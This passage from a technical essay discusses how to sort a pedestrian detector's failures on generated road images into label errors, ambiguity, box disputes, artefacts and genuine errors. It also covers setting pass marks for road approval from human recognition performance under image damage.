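At a minimum height of 25 pixels, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 57 per cent of the overlooked pedestrians but only 30 per cent of the misfitting boxes. The new annotators therefore also had some doubt about most of the overlooked people. But the original labels omit the 42 people in the bottom row even though they are at least 40 pixels tall and the new annotators largely agreed about them, so correctly detecting one of them counts as a false detection.

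Agreement tended to be low when pedestrians were distant, the light was poor, or people in a crowd partly hid one another. A search for failures to detect pedestrians behind parked vans at dusk is likely to produce more such scenes than KITTI contains.

When Penquitt and colleagues tried a simpler check, asking eleven people only whether the object was a pedestrian, the answers introduced several hundred new errors when measured against their full procedure. With eleven answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a soft label was about 0.41 wide on average, so many boxes fell on the wrong side of the cut-off by chance. The full procedure collected 48 answers per box on average and narrowed the interval to 0.24.

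Judging a box took about 125 seconds of annotators' time, and drawing it took about 104. For 100 failures, that comes to just over six hours, or less than €30 at the €4.50 an hour that Penquitt and colleagues paid, not counting the experts who removed duplicate boxes. Cost is therefore a poor reason for an approval authority to skip the full procedure on the failures that decide a test.

A follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), relabelled KITTI for seven classes, along with three other sets of images. Missing objects were the most common fault in all four, and wrong classes were rare. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a soft label of at least 0.8, 1.2 per cent of KITTI's original boxes had the wrong class, as did 0.1 per cent of those in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes.

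Penquitt and colleagues then scored the same detectors on the same KITTI images with the old and the new labels, using average precision, a summary score out of 100. YOLOv8-L, which had been fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. They think Grounding DINO had been finding objects that the old labels omitted. They used only objects with a soft label of at least 0.8, so ambiguity doesn't explain the change. However, some of the added objects are in regions that the original annotators had deliberately ignored, so the old labels were not wrong in every case.

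### When the dispute is about the box

Some boxes in KITTI fit badly partly because nobody had specified whether they should include the hidden part of a body. In the 2025 study by Penquitt and colleagues, some annotators drew boxes around the whole body, and others around only the part they could see. Penquitt and colleagues accept both approaches, provided that the choice suits the purpose.

A graded measure helps to separate these cases from real mistakes. Prokhorov and Kalinin (2026), in *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport*, match two annotators' boxes so as to keep the total cost as low as possible. Each pair of boxes has a cost that rises as the boxes move apart, with a further cost if the classes differ, and each unmatched box has a fixed cost. The position part is

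$$c_{\text{loc}} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{GIoU}}{2},$$

where GIoU is a version of IoU that also takes account of the gap between boxes that don't touch. If one box lies inside the other, the two measures are equal.

The woman's full box is 80 pixels wide and 200 tall. A box around her top 99 pixels has an IoU of 0.495 and fails a threshold of 0.5, while one around her top 101 pixels has an IoU of 0.505 and passes. The costs, 0.2525 and 0.2475, correctly reflect that the two boxes are almost the same. A tester who sees a miss with a cost this low should check which part of the body the label covers before blaming the detector. Prokhorov and Kalinin tested the measure on photographs of acne and scans of historical documents, so its fixed costs would need to be reset for road scenes.

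Annotators may also disagree about how many objects there are. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) lists five ways two people's annotations can differ: a badly fitting outline, a different class, a missed object, an extra object, and objects that one person merges and the other separates. The last is likely when there is a crowd at a crossing. If the generator's layout lists three pedestrians and the detector draws one box around all of them, it can be scored as three misses and a false detection, even when people can't separate the pedestrians either.

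Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also estimated how far such contradictions limit the achievable score. On LVIS, a set of everyday photographs in which two people had each annotated 5,000 images, they put the ceiling for average precision between 62.6 and 67.5. They note that the best detectors were already near the top of that range. If a test's labels contradict one another that much, even a very good detector will have many recorded failures.

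### An uncertain model is not proof of an ambiguous image

A model's own confidence may not reliably identify ambiguous images, so testers may not be able to use it to save much labelling. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 handwritten digits, out of 10,000 test images, on which a classifier was least certain. They considered only 18 possibly ambiguous. Many of the others were plain digits that were hard for the classifier, and some were not recognisable as digits.

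They call an image $x$ truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being right:

$$P(c \mid x) > 0 \ \text{ for more than one class } c.$$

This probability is a property of the task, not of any particular model. A mislabelled image differs from an ambiguous one because its recorded label has a probability of zero. An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that was too rare in the training data, although its class may be obvious to a person. The definition is too broad for a road test, since even a one per cent chance that the woman is a post would make her ambiguous, so a tester has to choose how much doubt makes an image ambiguous.

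Ambiguous test images are scarce, so Weiss and colleagues generate them. Their method, AmbiGuess, works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on only two classes, say 3s and 8s, and push the two classes into separate clusters in its latent space with a gap between them.
2. Divide the gap into a grid and estimate the probability of each class at the centre of every cell, using a part of the network that has learned to recognise the two clusters.
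3. Discard cells where one class is clearly more likely.
4. Draw points from the remaining cells, favouring those where a small step changes the picture a lot, and decode the points into images.
5. Keep the images whose two class probabilities are close, within 0.25 of each other for the test set.

Training on two classes at a time matters because a path from 0 to 7 through an ordinary latent space may pass through the 4s and produce clear 4s instead of images ambiguous between 0 and 7.

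Classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and AmbiGuess digits chose the likelier class only 53 per cent of the time, but their top two choices were the intended pair for 95 per cent of the images. When classifiers were trained on ordinary digits alone, their top two choices matched the intended pair for only 32 per cent. The higher figure may therefore mainly show that a classifier can learn the generator's labels. Weiss and colleagues checked 300 images of each kind themselves and found few bad digits, but did not run a full study with independent labellers.

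They used these images to test 16 runtime monitors, which they call supervisors. A monitor checks a model in use and raises an alarm when the model's answer may be unreliable. The table gives the scores of four monitors, on digits and then on small pictures of clothing. The score is the chance that the monitor rates a random problem image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5.

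| What the monitor measures | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the classifier spreads its scores (entropy) | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| The same, averaged over 20 classifiers | 0.97 / 0.89 | not tested | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Distance of the network's activations from those in training | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
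| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

The monitors that were best on ambiguous images were generally worse on the other three kinds, and vice versa. The distance measure even rated ambiguous images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. This is partly a result of the study design, because the classifiers had trained on other AmbiGuess images, which made the ambiguous test images familiar. In traffic, an ambiguous scene may also be unfamiliar, so the monitors' strengths may not divide as clearly. The images are also tiny and show one object each, so the scores are weak evidence of how well any monitor would do on a street at dusk.

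Later work also suggests that one uncertainty score is not enough. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) reports that entropy can't efficiently separate ambiguous digits from pictures of clothing, although only the clothing should be rejected. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses two scores. One compares the two most probable classes, and the other measures how typical the image is of the predicted class, which catches confident answers on strange images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tests whether uncertainty measures pick out everyday photographs on which annotators disagreed.

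*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, recommends monitors that detect several kinds of problem, because a vehicle may need to treat a blurred sign differently from a kind of sign it has never encountered. Monitor scores can help people sorting failures choose which images to examine first. The scores can't replace labellers, since a model may be very uncertain about a pedestrian whom everyone can see.

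### A sorting procedure

Before sorting the failures, the tester stores the generated image, the source image, the intended label and the detector's full output, and sets the thresholds. Each failure then goes through six steps.

1. Ask fresh labellers. Ten people who haven't seen the source image, the intended label or the detector's output say in their own words what is in the marked region. They may answer "nothing" or "cannot tell". At least nine must give the same answer for the image to count as settled.
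2. Ask again about the images that divided them. Twenty new people get clearer instructions, and at least 18 must agree. If they don't, or if they agree only that nobody can tell, record the image as ambiguous.
3. Score the detector against the human label. If its output is right, the cause was a wrong intended label or an object outside the task's scope. If its output is still wrong, keep the failure.
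4. Compare the boxes. If the detector gave the right class but its box didn't fit, five annotators draw their own boxes. If the detector's box passes the IoU threshold with at least two of theirs, record a disagreement over the box.
5. Run the detector on the unedited source image. If the source is a real photograph, labellers confirm its label and the detector makes the same error, record a genuine error.
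6. Check for artefacts. Pass the source image through the generator without asking for any change. If the detector fails on this neutral copy, record an artefact. Otherwise, repair any visible flaw in the failing image and run the detector again, then remake the requested change several times, including with a different generator. If the repair removes the failure, record an artefact. If the failure returns in most of the remakes, record a genuine error. If neither happens, record the case as unresolved.

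Step 1 uses an open question because proposing a class can influence people's answers. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared answers given with and without a proposed class. The proposal raised the share of people choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6.1 points in Cityscapes, but not at all in KITTI. The effect may therefore be small for road scenes, but a tester can't assume it is zero.

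Step 6 needs both the neutral copy and the remakes. The neutral copy reveals traces that the generator leaves on every image it processes, but not flaws that arise only with the requested change, such as a car with daylight shading in a night scene. An image generated from scratch has no source, so the tester has to skip step 5 and the neutral copy, which makes the verdict weaker.

Here is an invented example with 100 recorded failures, all from edited photographs.

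| Step | Failures examined | Result | Still to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fresh labellers | 100 | 78 settled, 22 divided | 100 |
| 2. Second panel | 22 | 7 settled, 15 ambiguous | 85 |
| 3. Human label | 85 | 13 wrong intended labels, 6 outside the scope | 66 |
| 4. Boxes | 66 | 8 disagreements over the box | 58 |
| 5. Source image | 58 | 9 genuine errors | 49 |
| 6. Artefact check | 49 | 19 artefacts, 27 genuine errors, 3 unresolved | 0 |

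In step 1, labellers confirm the intended label of 58 images. For 14 others, they agree on a different class or that nothing is there, and for six, they agree that there is an object without a class. The second panel confirms the intended label of five more images and gives two a different label, bringing the number of images whose human label differs from the intended one to 16. The detector is right about 13 of these. It is wrong about the other three, where its output matches neither the intended label nor the human one, so those three stay in. It correctly reports nothing at the six objects without a class.

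Of the 66 failures that reach step 4, 11 involve a box of the right class that doesn't fit, and eight of those boxes match what some annotators drew. In step 6, the detector fails on 14 neutral copies, and repairing a flaw removes another five failures. For 27 images, the failure returns in most remakes, and for three it varies from one remake to the next.

The procedure identifies 36 of 100 recorded failures as detector errors. The real proportion could be much higher or lower, and it will fall as detectors improve, because faulty labels will then make up more of the failures. Some of the 36 images may still be ambiguous, since a panel of ten can agree by chance on an image that would divide a larger group.

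The order of the steps affects the totals. If an artefact such as a smear makes the woman hard to recognise, this procedure records the image as ambiguous because it checks for ambiguity first. The generator's developers would want to know about the smear, so it is worth checking ambiguous images for artefacts too and recording both results.

Sorting only the recorded failures also favours the detector, because it can only reduce their number. Faulty labels can hide errors too. For example, a detector that overlooked the same 228 KITTI pedestrians as the original annotators would have no recorded misses for them. The tester should therefore put a random sample of the recorded passes through the first three steps and add any errors found to the failure count.

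False detections need a similar check for objects missing from the file. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 2 per cent of Grounding DINO's apparent false detections on KITTI pointed to a label fault, so checking all of them would be wasteful. Of the detections above the best confidence cut-off, 57 per cent pointed to a fault, and these revealed 62 per cent of all the known faults. Such a cut-off is useful for cleaning a large data set, but a test that counts individual failures should still examine every apparent false detection.

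### What to do with the ambiguous images

The tester still has to decide how to score the 15 ambiguous images. Counting them as errors raises the total from 36 to 51, and deleting them leaves it at 36.

Schwirten and colleagues saw better results on a test with fewer hidden people, and deleting ambiguous images has the same effect. Labellers are more likely to disagree about scenes with poor light, long distances or obstacles, so those scenes lose the most images. A detector could then get an excellent score for driving at dusk from only the easiest dusk scenes. A tester who deletes ambiguous images should at least report how many came from each kind of scene.

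Scoring ambiguous images as errors causes a different problem. Suppose a test contains 300 clear pedestrians and 100 ambiguous shapes that might be pedestrians or nothing. Two detectors each miss six of the clear pedestrians. One reports a pedestrian for 20 of the ambiguous shapes, and the other for 90.

| Treatment of the doubtful shapes | Detector reporting 20 | Detector reporting 90 |
|---|---|---|
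| Delete them | 2.0% missed | 2.0% missed |
| Count every unreported shape as a miss | 21.5% missed | 4.0% missed |

The second row rewards a maker whose detector reports a person at nearly every dark shape. If half the shapes were posts and bins, the detector reporting 90 would make the vehicle react to about 45 of them, and the detector reporting 20 would miss about 40 real people. Deletion hides this difference, which would matter a great deal on the road.

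A fairer test would examine how uncertain the detector is and what the vehicle does about it. For the uncertainty, the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues offers a score called Average Similarity, which replaces the usual right-or-wrong verdict with the similarity between two probability distributions:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|.$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of annotators who chose class $c$, and $q_c$ is the probability the detector assigns to that class. Suppose six of eleven people see a pedestrian at the edge of the van and five see nothing. A detector that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.5 scores 0.95, one that puts it at 0.97 scores 0.58, and one that puts it at 0.02 scores 0.47.

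Penquitt and colleagues tested detectors on a set of everyday photographs and found no correlation between average precision and how closely the detectors' probabilities matched people's answers. A detector can therefore do well on average precision, the standard measure, and still assign high confidence where people are divided. Most of the detectors don't produce a full set of probabilities, so the researchers constructed one from the scores, and some of the mismatch may come from that conversion.

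The similarity score also uses the split among labellers as the correct answer. Even if 55 per cent of people see a pedestrian in an image, the share of such shapes that are pedestrians may be different. A generated image doesn't show a real street, so no one can check whether a pedestrian was there. A tester can therefore reasonably require only that the detector avoid near-certainty in either direction.

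The uncertainty must also reach the system that controls the vehicle. If the confidence threshold is 0.5 and the detector gives the shape 0.4, post-processing usually removes the box, and the vehicle carries on as if the road were empty. One solution is to use two thresholds, so that the vehicle slows down or leaves more room for a box above the lower one and yields to a box above the higher one. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance by almost two-thirds, because that distance grows with the square of the speed. It also gives the detector more time to determine from later frames whether the shape is a person.

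To test this, the authority would need three groups of matched scenes: one with a clear pedestrian behind the van, one with the doubtful shape, and one with plainly nobody there. The vehicle should yield in the first group, slow down in the second and drive normally in the third. Without the third group, a manufacturer could pass the test with a vehicle that crawls past every parked van.

The results of Weiss and colleagues suggest that a detector's class probabilities won't cover every case. Entropy may flag a shape that could be a person or a post, but it can miss an unfamiliar object that the model confidently misclassifies. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) therefore includes both uncertainty estimates and the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs under runtime error detection. None of these studies measured whether a vehicle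 slowed down for a shape that people couldn't identify. Until a study does, the results for the 100 failures should list the 36 genuine errors, 15 ambiguous images and three unresolved cases separately.

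## Using human performance to set the pass mark

Sorting the failures gives an authority a count of genuine detector errors, but the authority still has to decide how many to accept. Neither detectors nor drivers find every pedestrian, so one option is to set the pass mark at what people can recognise in the same images.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's. If people recognise cars through light frost as reliably as through clean glass, a vision system should do so too. The rule no longer applies once the frost is thick enough for people to make more mistakes.

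### The human-tolerated range

The rule needs a measure of change that reflects what people see. The setting on an image filter is a poor one, because brightening a dark street makes a car easier to recognise and brightening a sunlit street makes it harder. Hu and colleagues instead combine two existing measures of image quality, both of which compare an altered image $x'$ with its original $x$. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite if the change is invisible to people. Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy and more than 1 for an improved one. The visual change is

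$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR} = \infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF} > 1,\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A value of 0 means no visible harm, and a value of 1 means that none of the original's visual information is left.

The experiment used eight types of image change that could cause a hazard on the road, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. Each type had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs. About 2,000 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and said whether it showed a car. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

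Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. The human-tolerated range runs from 0 to that point, $t_c$. A second threshold, $t_p$, marks where people start changing their answers significantly more often than after very slight alterations. The table gives both thresholds for the four changes tested on ImageNet photographs and the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

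| Change | ImageNet, $t_c$ | ImageNet, $t_p$ | CIFAR-10, $t_c$ | CIFAR-10, $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead.) People tolerate much less frost on the small pictures, so an authority can't reuse a threshold for a camera with a different resolution. Hu and colleagues expect the human data to be reusable for road scenes from the same area taken with similar cameras. A new task, kind of image or type of change needs a new experiment.

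The thresholds also depend on how many people take part. Suppose viewers are right about 95 per cent of the original photographs. With 100 answers at a given level of frost, accuracy has to fall to 90 per cent before the drop is statistically significant, but with 1,000 answers a fall to just under 94 per cent is enough. A small experiment therefore tends to produce a wider range of frost levels that the detector has to cover. An authority could avoid this by deciding beforehand how large a drop in human accuracy matters and recruiting enough people to detect it.

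### The two requirements

The first requirement, correctness preservation, is that the model performs at least as well on altered images within the range as on the originals:

$$m(f, f^*, P_{t_c}) \ge m(f, f^*, P_0).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $f^*$ gives the true labels, and $m$ is a performance measure such as accuracy. $P_0$ stands for the original images and $P_{t_c}$ for altered images whose visual change $\Delta_v$ is at most $t_c$. For frost on ImageNet, accuracy must not fall when the visual change is at most $t_c = 0.84$.

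The second requirement, prediction preservation, needs no true labels. It concerns the share $s$ of image pairs for which the model gives the same answer before and after the change:

$$s(f, P_{t_p}) \ge s(f, P_\epsilon),$$

where $P_\epsilon$ contains only the pairs with the slightest changes. Hu and colleagues compare with these pairs instead of demanding 100 per cent, because even a tiny change can alter an answer. For frost the limit is 0.91.

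Both requirements compare the model with its own performance, so neither is a pass mark by itself. Hu and colleagues illustrate the first with a classifier that passes although it is right about only one of three original photographs and a third of the altered ones. A detector that always missed the woman behind the van would fully satisfy the second. People's performance determines how much the test's images are altered, but an authority would still have to set a minimum accuracy.

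### What the experiment found in 13 classifiers

Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers and compared the results with two standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Those benchmarks apply each change at five preset strengths, so they have few or no images in parts of the range that humans tolerate.

The difference changed the ranking of some models. RLAT had the highest accuracy of seven models on the benchmark's JPEG-compressed images, at 99.1 per cent, but came fifth over the human-tolerated range, at 94.4 per cent. A related model came second on the benchmark and second on correctness preservation, but last on prediction preservation. It gave the same answer before and after compression for 93.7 per cent of pairs, below the required 99.9 per cent, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

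None of the 13 models met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. This sounds worse than it is, because the statistical test is very strict. Let $\Delta m$ be the estimated drop in accuracy and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A model passes only if

$$\Delta m + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0.$$

If a model's true accuracy doesn't change, its estimated drop varies around zero, so it would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, the estimated drop under Gaussian noise was 0.45 percentage points and $\sigma$ was 0.61, so the left side comes to 1.45 points and the model fails. To pass with that $\sigma$, its accuracy would have had to be one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones.

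People's range extends until the data show a drop, whereas the model fails unless the data show that there is no drop. A fairer rule would allow both the same margin. If the authority allowed a drop of 2 points, ResNet50 would pass on noise, but it would fail if the authority allowed only 1 point.

A small drop in accuracy can matter when accuracy starts high. Under frost, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.57 to 99.07 per cent, so its errors more than doubled. The authority should therefore set the margin in terms of errors, and for a road test in terms of missed pedestrians.

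### Comparing people and machines over the whole range

In a successor study, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, dropped the threshold and compared people with networks at every level of visual change. They used 14 types of change and 7,718 participants, who again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds but had to choose among 16 classes. If $h(v)$ is people's accuracy at visual change $v$ and $a(v)$ is the network's, their main index is

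$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\ h(v)-a(v))\,dv}{\int_0^1 h(v)\,dv}.$$

The index is 1 only if the network matches or beats people at every level of image damage. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time at every level, while a network is right 80 per cent of the time in the milder half of the range and always right in the harsher half. Both average 90 per cent, but the network's index is 0.94 because its lead on badly damaged images can't make up for its errors on clearer ones. This property suits road approval, where excellent detection in blizzards doesn't excuse missing a pedestrian in clear weather.

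No network matched human accuracy over the full range, and the gap was largest for blur. Shen and colleagues narrowed the gap by training networks further. Training a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 suitably altered images raised its score on frost from 0.52 to 0.69.

They also found that people reacted almost identically to four kinds of noise, and to five kinds of blur, while networks did not. Most networks coped better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise when the damage was heavy. An authority could therefore measure human performance once for each family of changes, but would have to test the detector on every change in the family.

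### From classification to detection

A detector has to find an object as well as name it. In Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, the remedy is to split detection into two parts, each with its own human experiment and time limit. People first locate objects and then classify objects that somebody has already located. The same split applies to precision, the share of a detector's boxes that are right:

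$$\text{Precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{Precision}_{\text{location}} \times \text{Precision}_{\text{class given location}}.$$

If neither factor falls when the images are changed, their product won't fall either, but the product can also stay the same when one factor falls and the other rises. Suppose the factors are 0.8 and 0.9 on original images and 0.9 and 0.8 on frosted ones. The product is 0.72 both times, although the detector has become worse at classifying.

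Scoring location and classification separately can reveal differences between detectors that don't show in a summary score. Two detectors had the same average precision, 0.39, for finding people in a set of everyday photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how far they met the human-based requirements, one scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for classification, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. An engineer would have to improve them in different ways.

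Precision ignores missed objects. A detector that finds one pedestrian out of ten and reports nothing else has perfect precision, so a road test also needs recall, the share of real objects found. *Reliability Requirements*, a supplement to the 2023 paper, estimates a human-tolerated range for each measure and uses the smaller one. This gives a cautious estimate of what people can do, but it also makes the detector's test easier. If people still find pedestrians in heavy frost but start reporting some who aren't there, the false reports shorten the range in which the detector has to avoid misses.

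### When a generator changes the content

All these experiments alter an existing photograph in ways that leave its objects in place. Shen and colleagues note that VIF restricts their method to pixel-level changes and that even geometric changes would need another measure. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) left changes to things like a pedestrian's clothes for future work because they couldn't express them as formal transformations. None of these studies extends the rule to images from a generative model.

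For such images, both large and small distances from an original can mislead. A generator that turns a summer street into an autumn one changes most of the pixels, but people may recognise the woman behind the van just as easily. Erasing only the woman changes the right answer while altering very few pixels. An image made from random numbers has no original to compare with.

The authority would have to measure human performance on the generated image itself. One group of labellers, with as much time as they need, would first establish what it shows. A second group would see it briefly, mixed with similar scenes that contain no pedestrian. Let $h(x)$ be the share of the second group who report the woman. This share could replace $\Delta_v$, and the requirement would become

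$$P(\text{found} \mid \text{generated},\ h(x) \ge h_0) \ \ge\ P(\text{found} \mid \text{real},\ h(x) \ge h_0) - \delta,$$

where "found" means that the detector finds the pedestrian, $h_0$ is a visibility level such as 0.9, and $\delta$ is the allowed margin. In words, the detector must do nearly as well on generated pedestrians whom people notice at a glance as on real ones whom people notice equally well.

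The scenes without a pedestrian show which viewers report one in every scene. The second group also has to be fairly large, because if 18 of 20 viewers report the woman, the true share of people who would report her could still be as low as 72 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

The detector's hit rate can be fairly compared with people's only on images that the tester generated without regard to the detector's answers. Among images kept because the detector missed the pedestrian, its hit rate is zero by construction. Showing those images to people briefly can still help to rank the failures by seriousness. A miss that 19 of 20 people would have avoided at a glance is more serious than one that people avoid only after studying the picture.

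A tester can also reintroduce $\Delta_v$ after labellers have confirmed a clear generated scene, by treating that scene as the original and darkening or blurring it step by step. The tester still knows the correct answer, even at levels where nobody can see the woman.

### A labeller's time and a driver's glance

The first objection to a human pass mark is that a labeller studying a still picture is not in the same position as a driver. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed how much viewing time can matter in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs so that ten neural networks would mistake, say, a cat for a dog. To each network they added a layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of view. Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds and chose between the two classes.

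Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones. The alteration might simply have made the pictures harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also added the same pattern upside down. They found that 22 of the 35 did worse with the pattern the right way up. In another test, they showed pictures of neither class, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and people chose the targeted class more than half the time. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the true class.

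An image altered to fool several networks can also become harder for people to identify when they see it only briefly. If brief viewing sets the pass mark, a search for detector failures may produce some images that people also get wrong, and the detector's errors on those images would then not count against it. Elsayed and colleagues used altered photographs rather than generated scenes, so the size of this effect for road images is unknown.

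The objection has force, but it justifies using two groups of viewers, not abandoning human performance. People with unlimited time better indicate what an image shows, while people with limited time better indicate what a driver might notice. Choosing the time limit is harder. Hu and colleagues took their 200-millisecond limit from earlier research that aimed to make human and machine vision comparable, not from research on driving. A vehicle at 30 km/h covers only 1.7 metres in that time, and a driver approaching the van would normally see it for much longer. On the other hand, the participants had the advantage of knowing that they were looking for a car and having nothing else to do. An authority would need measurements from people who are driving, perhaps in a simulator, before it could say that any limit represents the length of a driver's glance.

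Small changes can influence people even without a time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. When the alteration was at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose the copy altered towards the category in the question 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A neural network that was not used to make the alterations chose that copy 85.3 per cent of the time.

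Read literally, this would leave almost no human-tolerated range, because an almost invisible change did affect people's decisions. But the participants were choosing between two nearly identical pictures, neither of which showed a cat. People made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to name what a single altered picture showed. The relevant decision for approval is whether a pedestrian is there, and a two-point shift in the comparison task is no reason to approve a detector that misses one.

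Researchers disagree about how much people and networks have in common when classifying adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably predict the labels machines give these images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of that agreement to educated guesses based on colour and the limited choice of answers, and reports that agreement fell to near chance under tighter controls. If the second paper is right, a human pass mark will excuse few of the detector's adversarial failures, because people rarely make the same mistakes.

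### When the human standard is too low or too high

People see badly at night and in fog, and a vehicle may carry sensors that work better in those conditions. Lidar measures distance with its own laser light, and radar uses radio waves, so either might detect the woman when the camera image is almost black. A standard based on what people can see would then allow a miss that the vehicle could have avoided.

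Even camera-based networks sometimes outperform people. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the three best networks were more accurate than people on images with heavy Gaussian noise, where the visual change exceeded 0.85. A test that stopped where people begin to fail would not measure that ability.

The usual reply is that human performance is a minimum. In the 2020 paper, Hu and colleagues describe their requirements as only part of the minimum for a system. An authority can demand more, but it needs to know the right answer when people can't supply it. Elsayed and colleagues point out that any attempt to fool people who have unlimited time would need a better source of truth than human labels. That source could be lidar or a later frame for a real scene, or the clear version that people confirmed before the tester darkened it for a generated one. If a generated shape was unrecognisable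 from the start, no standard above the human one is possible, because there was no real object to identify.

The opposite objection is that testing on a single camera frame is too strict. A vehicle can miss the woman in one frame, detect her in the next or by lidar, and still stop in time. Hu and colleagues chose their image changes from a checklist of computer-vision hazards, but left out the entries about time and about several observers because a change to one image can't represent them. Their requirements therefore don't address how a vehicle combines evidence from different frames or sensors.

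Extra frames help less if the misses share a cause. Suppose a detector misses the woman in 20 per cent of single frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss her in three consecutive frames 0.8 per cent of the time. But suppose the overall rate is still 20 per cent, the van's colour hides her in every frame in 5 per cent of approaches, and the other misses are random. The detector then misses her in three consecutive frames 5.4 per cent of the time, nearly seven times as often. The failures that Zarei and colleagues found also tended to persist in generated video, which suggests that failures on adversarial images may often have lasting causes.

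A manufacturer who argues that other frames or sensors make up for a miss should therefore have to show that these detect the woman in the same scene. The authority could set the pass mark for the whole vehicle, for example by requiring it to recognise her in time to stop. The single-frame result would then show how often the vehicle has to rely on other frames or sensors. A generated photograph contains no laser measurements, so it can't test whether lidar would detect her. For that, the manufacturer would need a simulated scene with matching sensor data or a real van with a dummy behind it.

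## Whether failures on generated images also occur on real roads

Labellers can confirm that the generated image shows a woman behind a van, and a brief viewing test can show that a driver would probably notice her. Neither check explains why the detector missed her. A generator can leave traces too faint for people to see, such as cloth or tarmac that is slightly too smooth, and these may have caused the miss. If so, the detector would find a real woman behind a real van in the same light, and the miss would be poor evidence that the vehicle would fail on real roads.

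A detector's failures on generated and real images can agree in trend or on individual objects. They agree in trend if the conditions that make detection hard in generated images, such as dusk or a half-hidden body, also make it hard in photographs. They agree on an individual object if the detector misses a woman in a generated image and also misses her in a matching photograph. Agreement in trend is enough for an engineer deciding what data to collect next, but an authority that counts a particular miss against a vehicle needs agreement on that object.

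### Traces that people do not notice

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), reports that synthetic images tend to vary less than photographs in their high-frequency content (changes in brightness over a few pixels), probably because their textures are less varied. Detectors do better on real photographs when trained with a method that adds random variation to the frequencies of synthetic images. Fine detail that people hardly notice can therefore affect a detector's performance.

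This evidence comes from detectors trained on synthetic images and then used on real ones. In an approval test, the detector has been trained mostly on photographs and is tested on generated images. The same mismatch between synthetic and real images could cause failures there, but the training result doesn't show how many.

A search for failures is likely to collect such cases, because it keeps any image the detector gets wrong, whatever the reason. Like faulty labels, these cases make up a larger share of the failures as the detector improves, unless the improvement also makes it less sensitive to the traces. But human labelling can't remove them, because their labels are correct.

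### Whether the same conditions are hard

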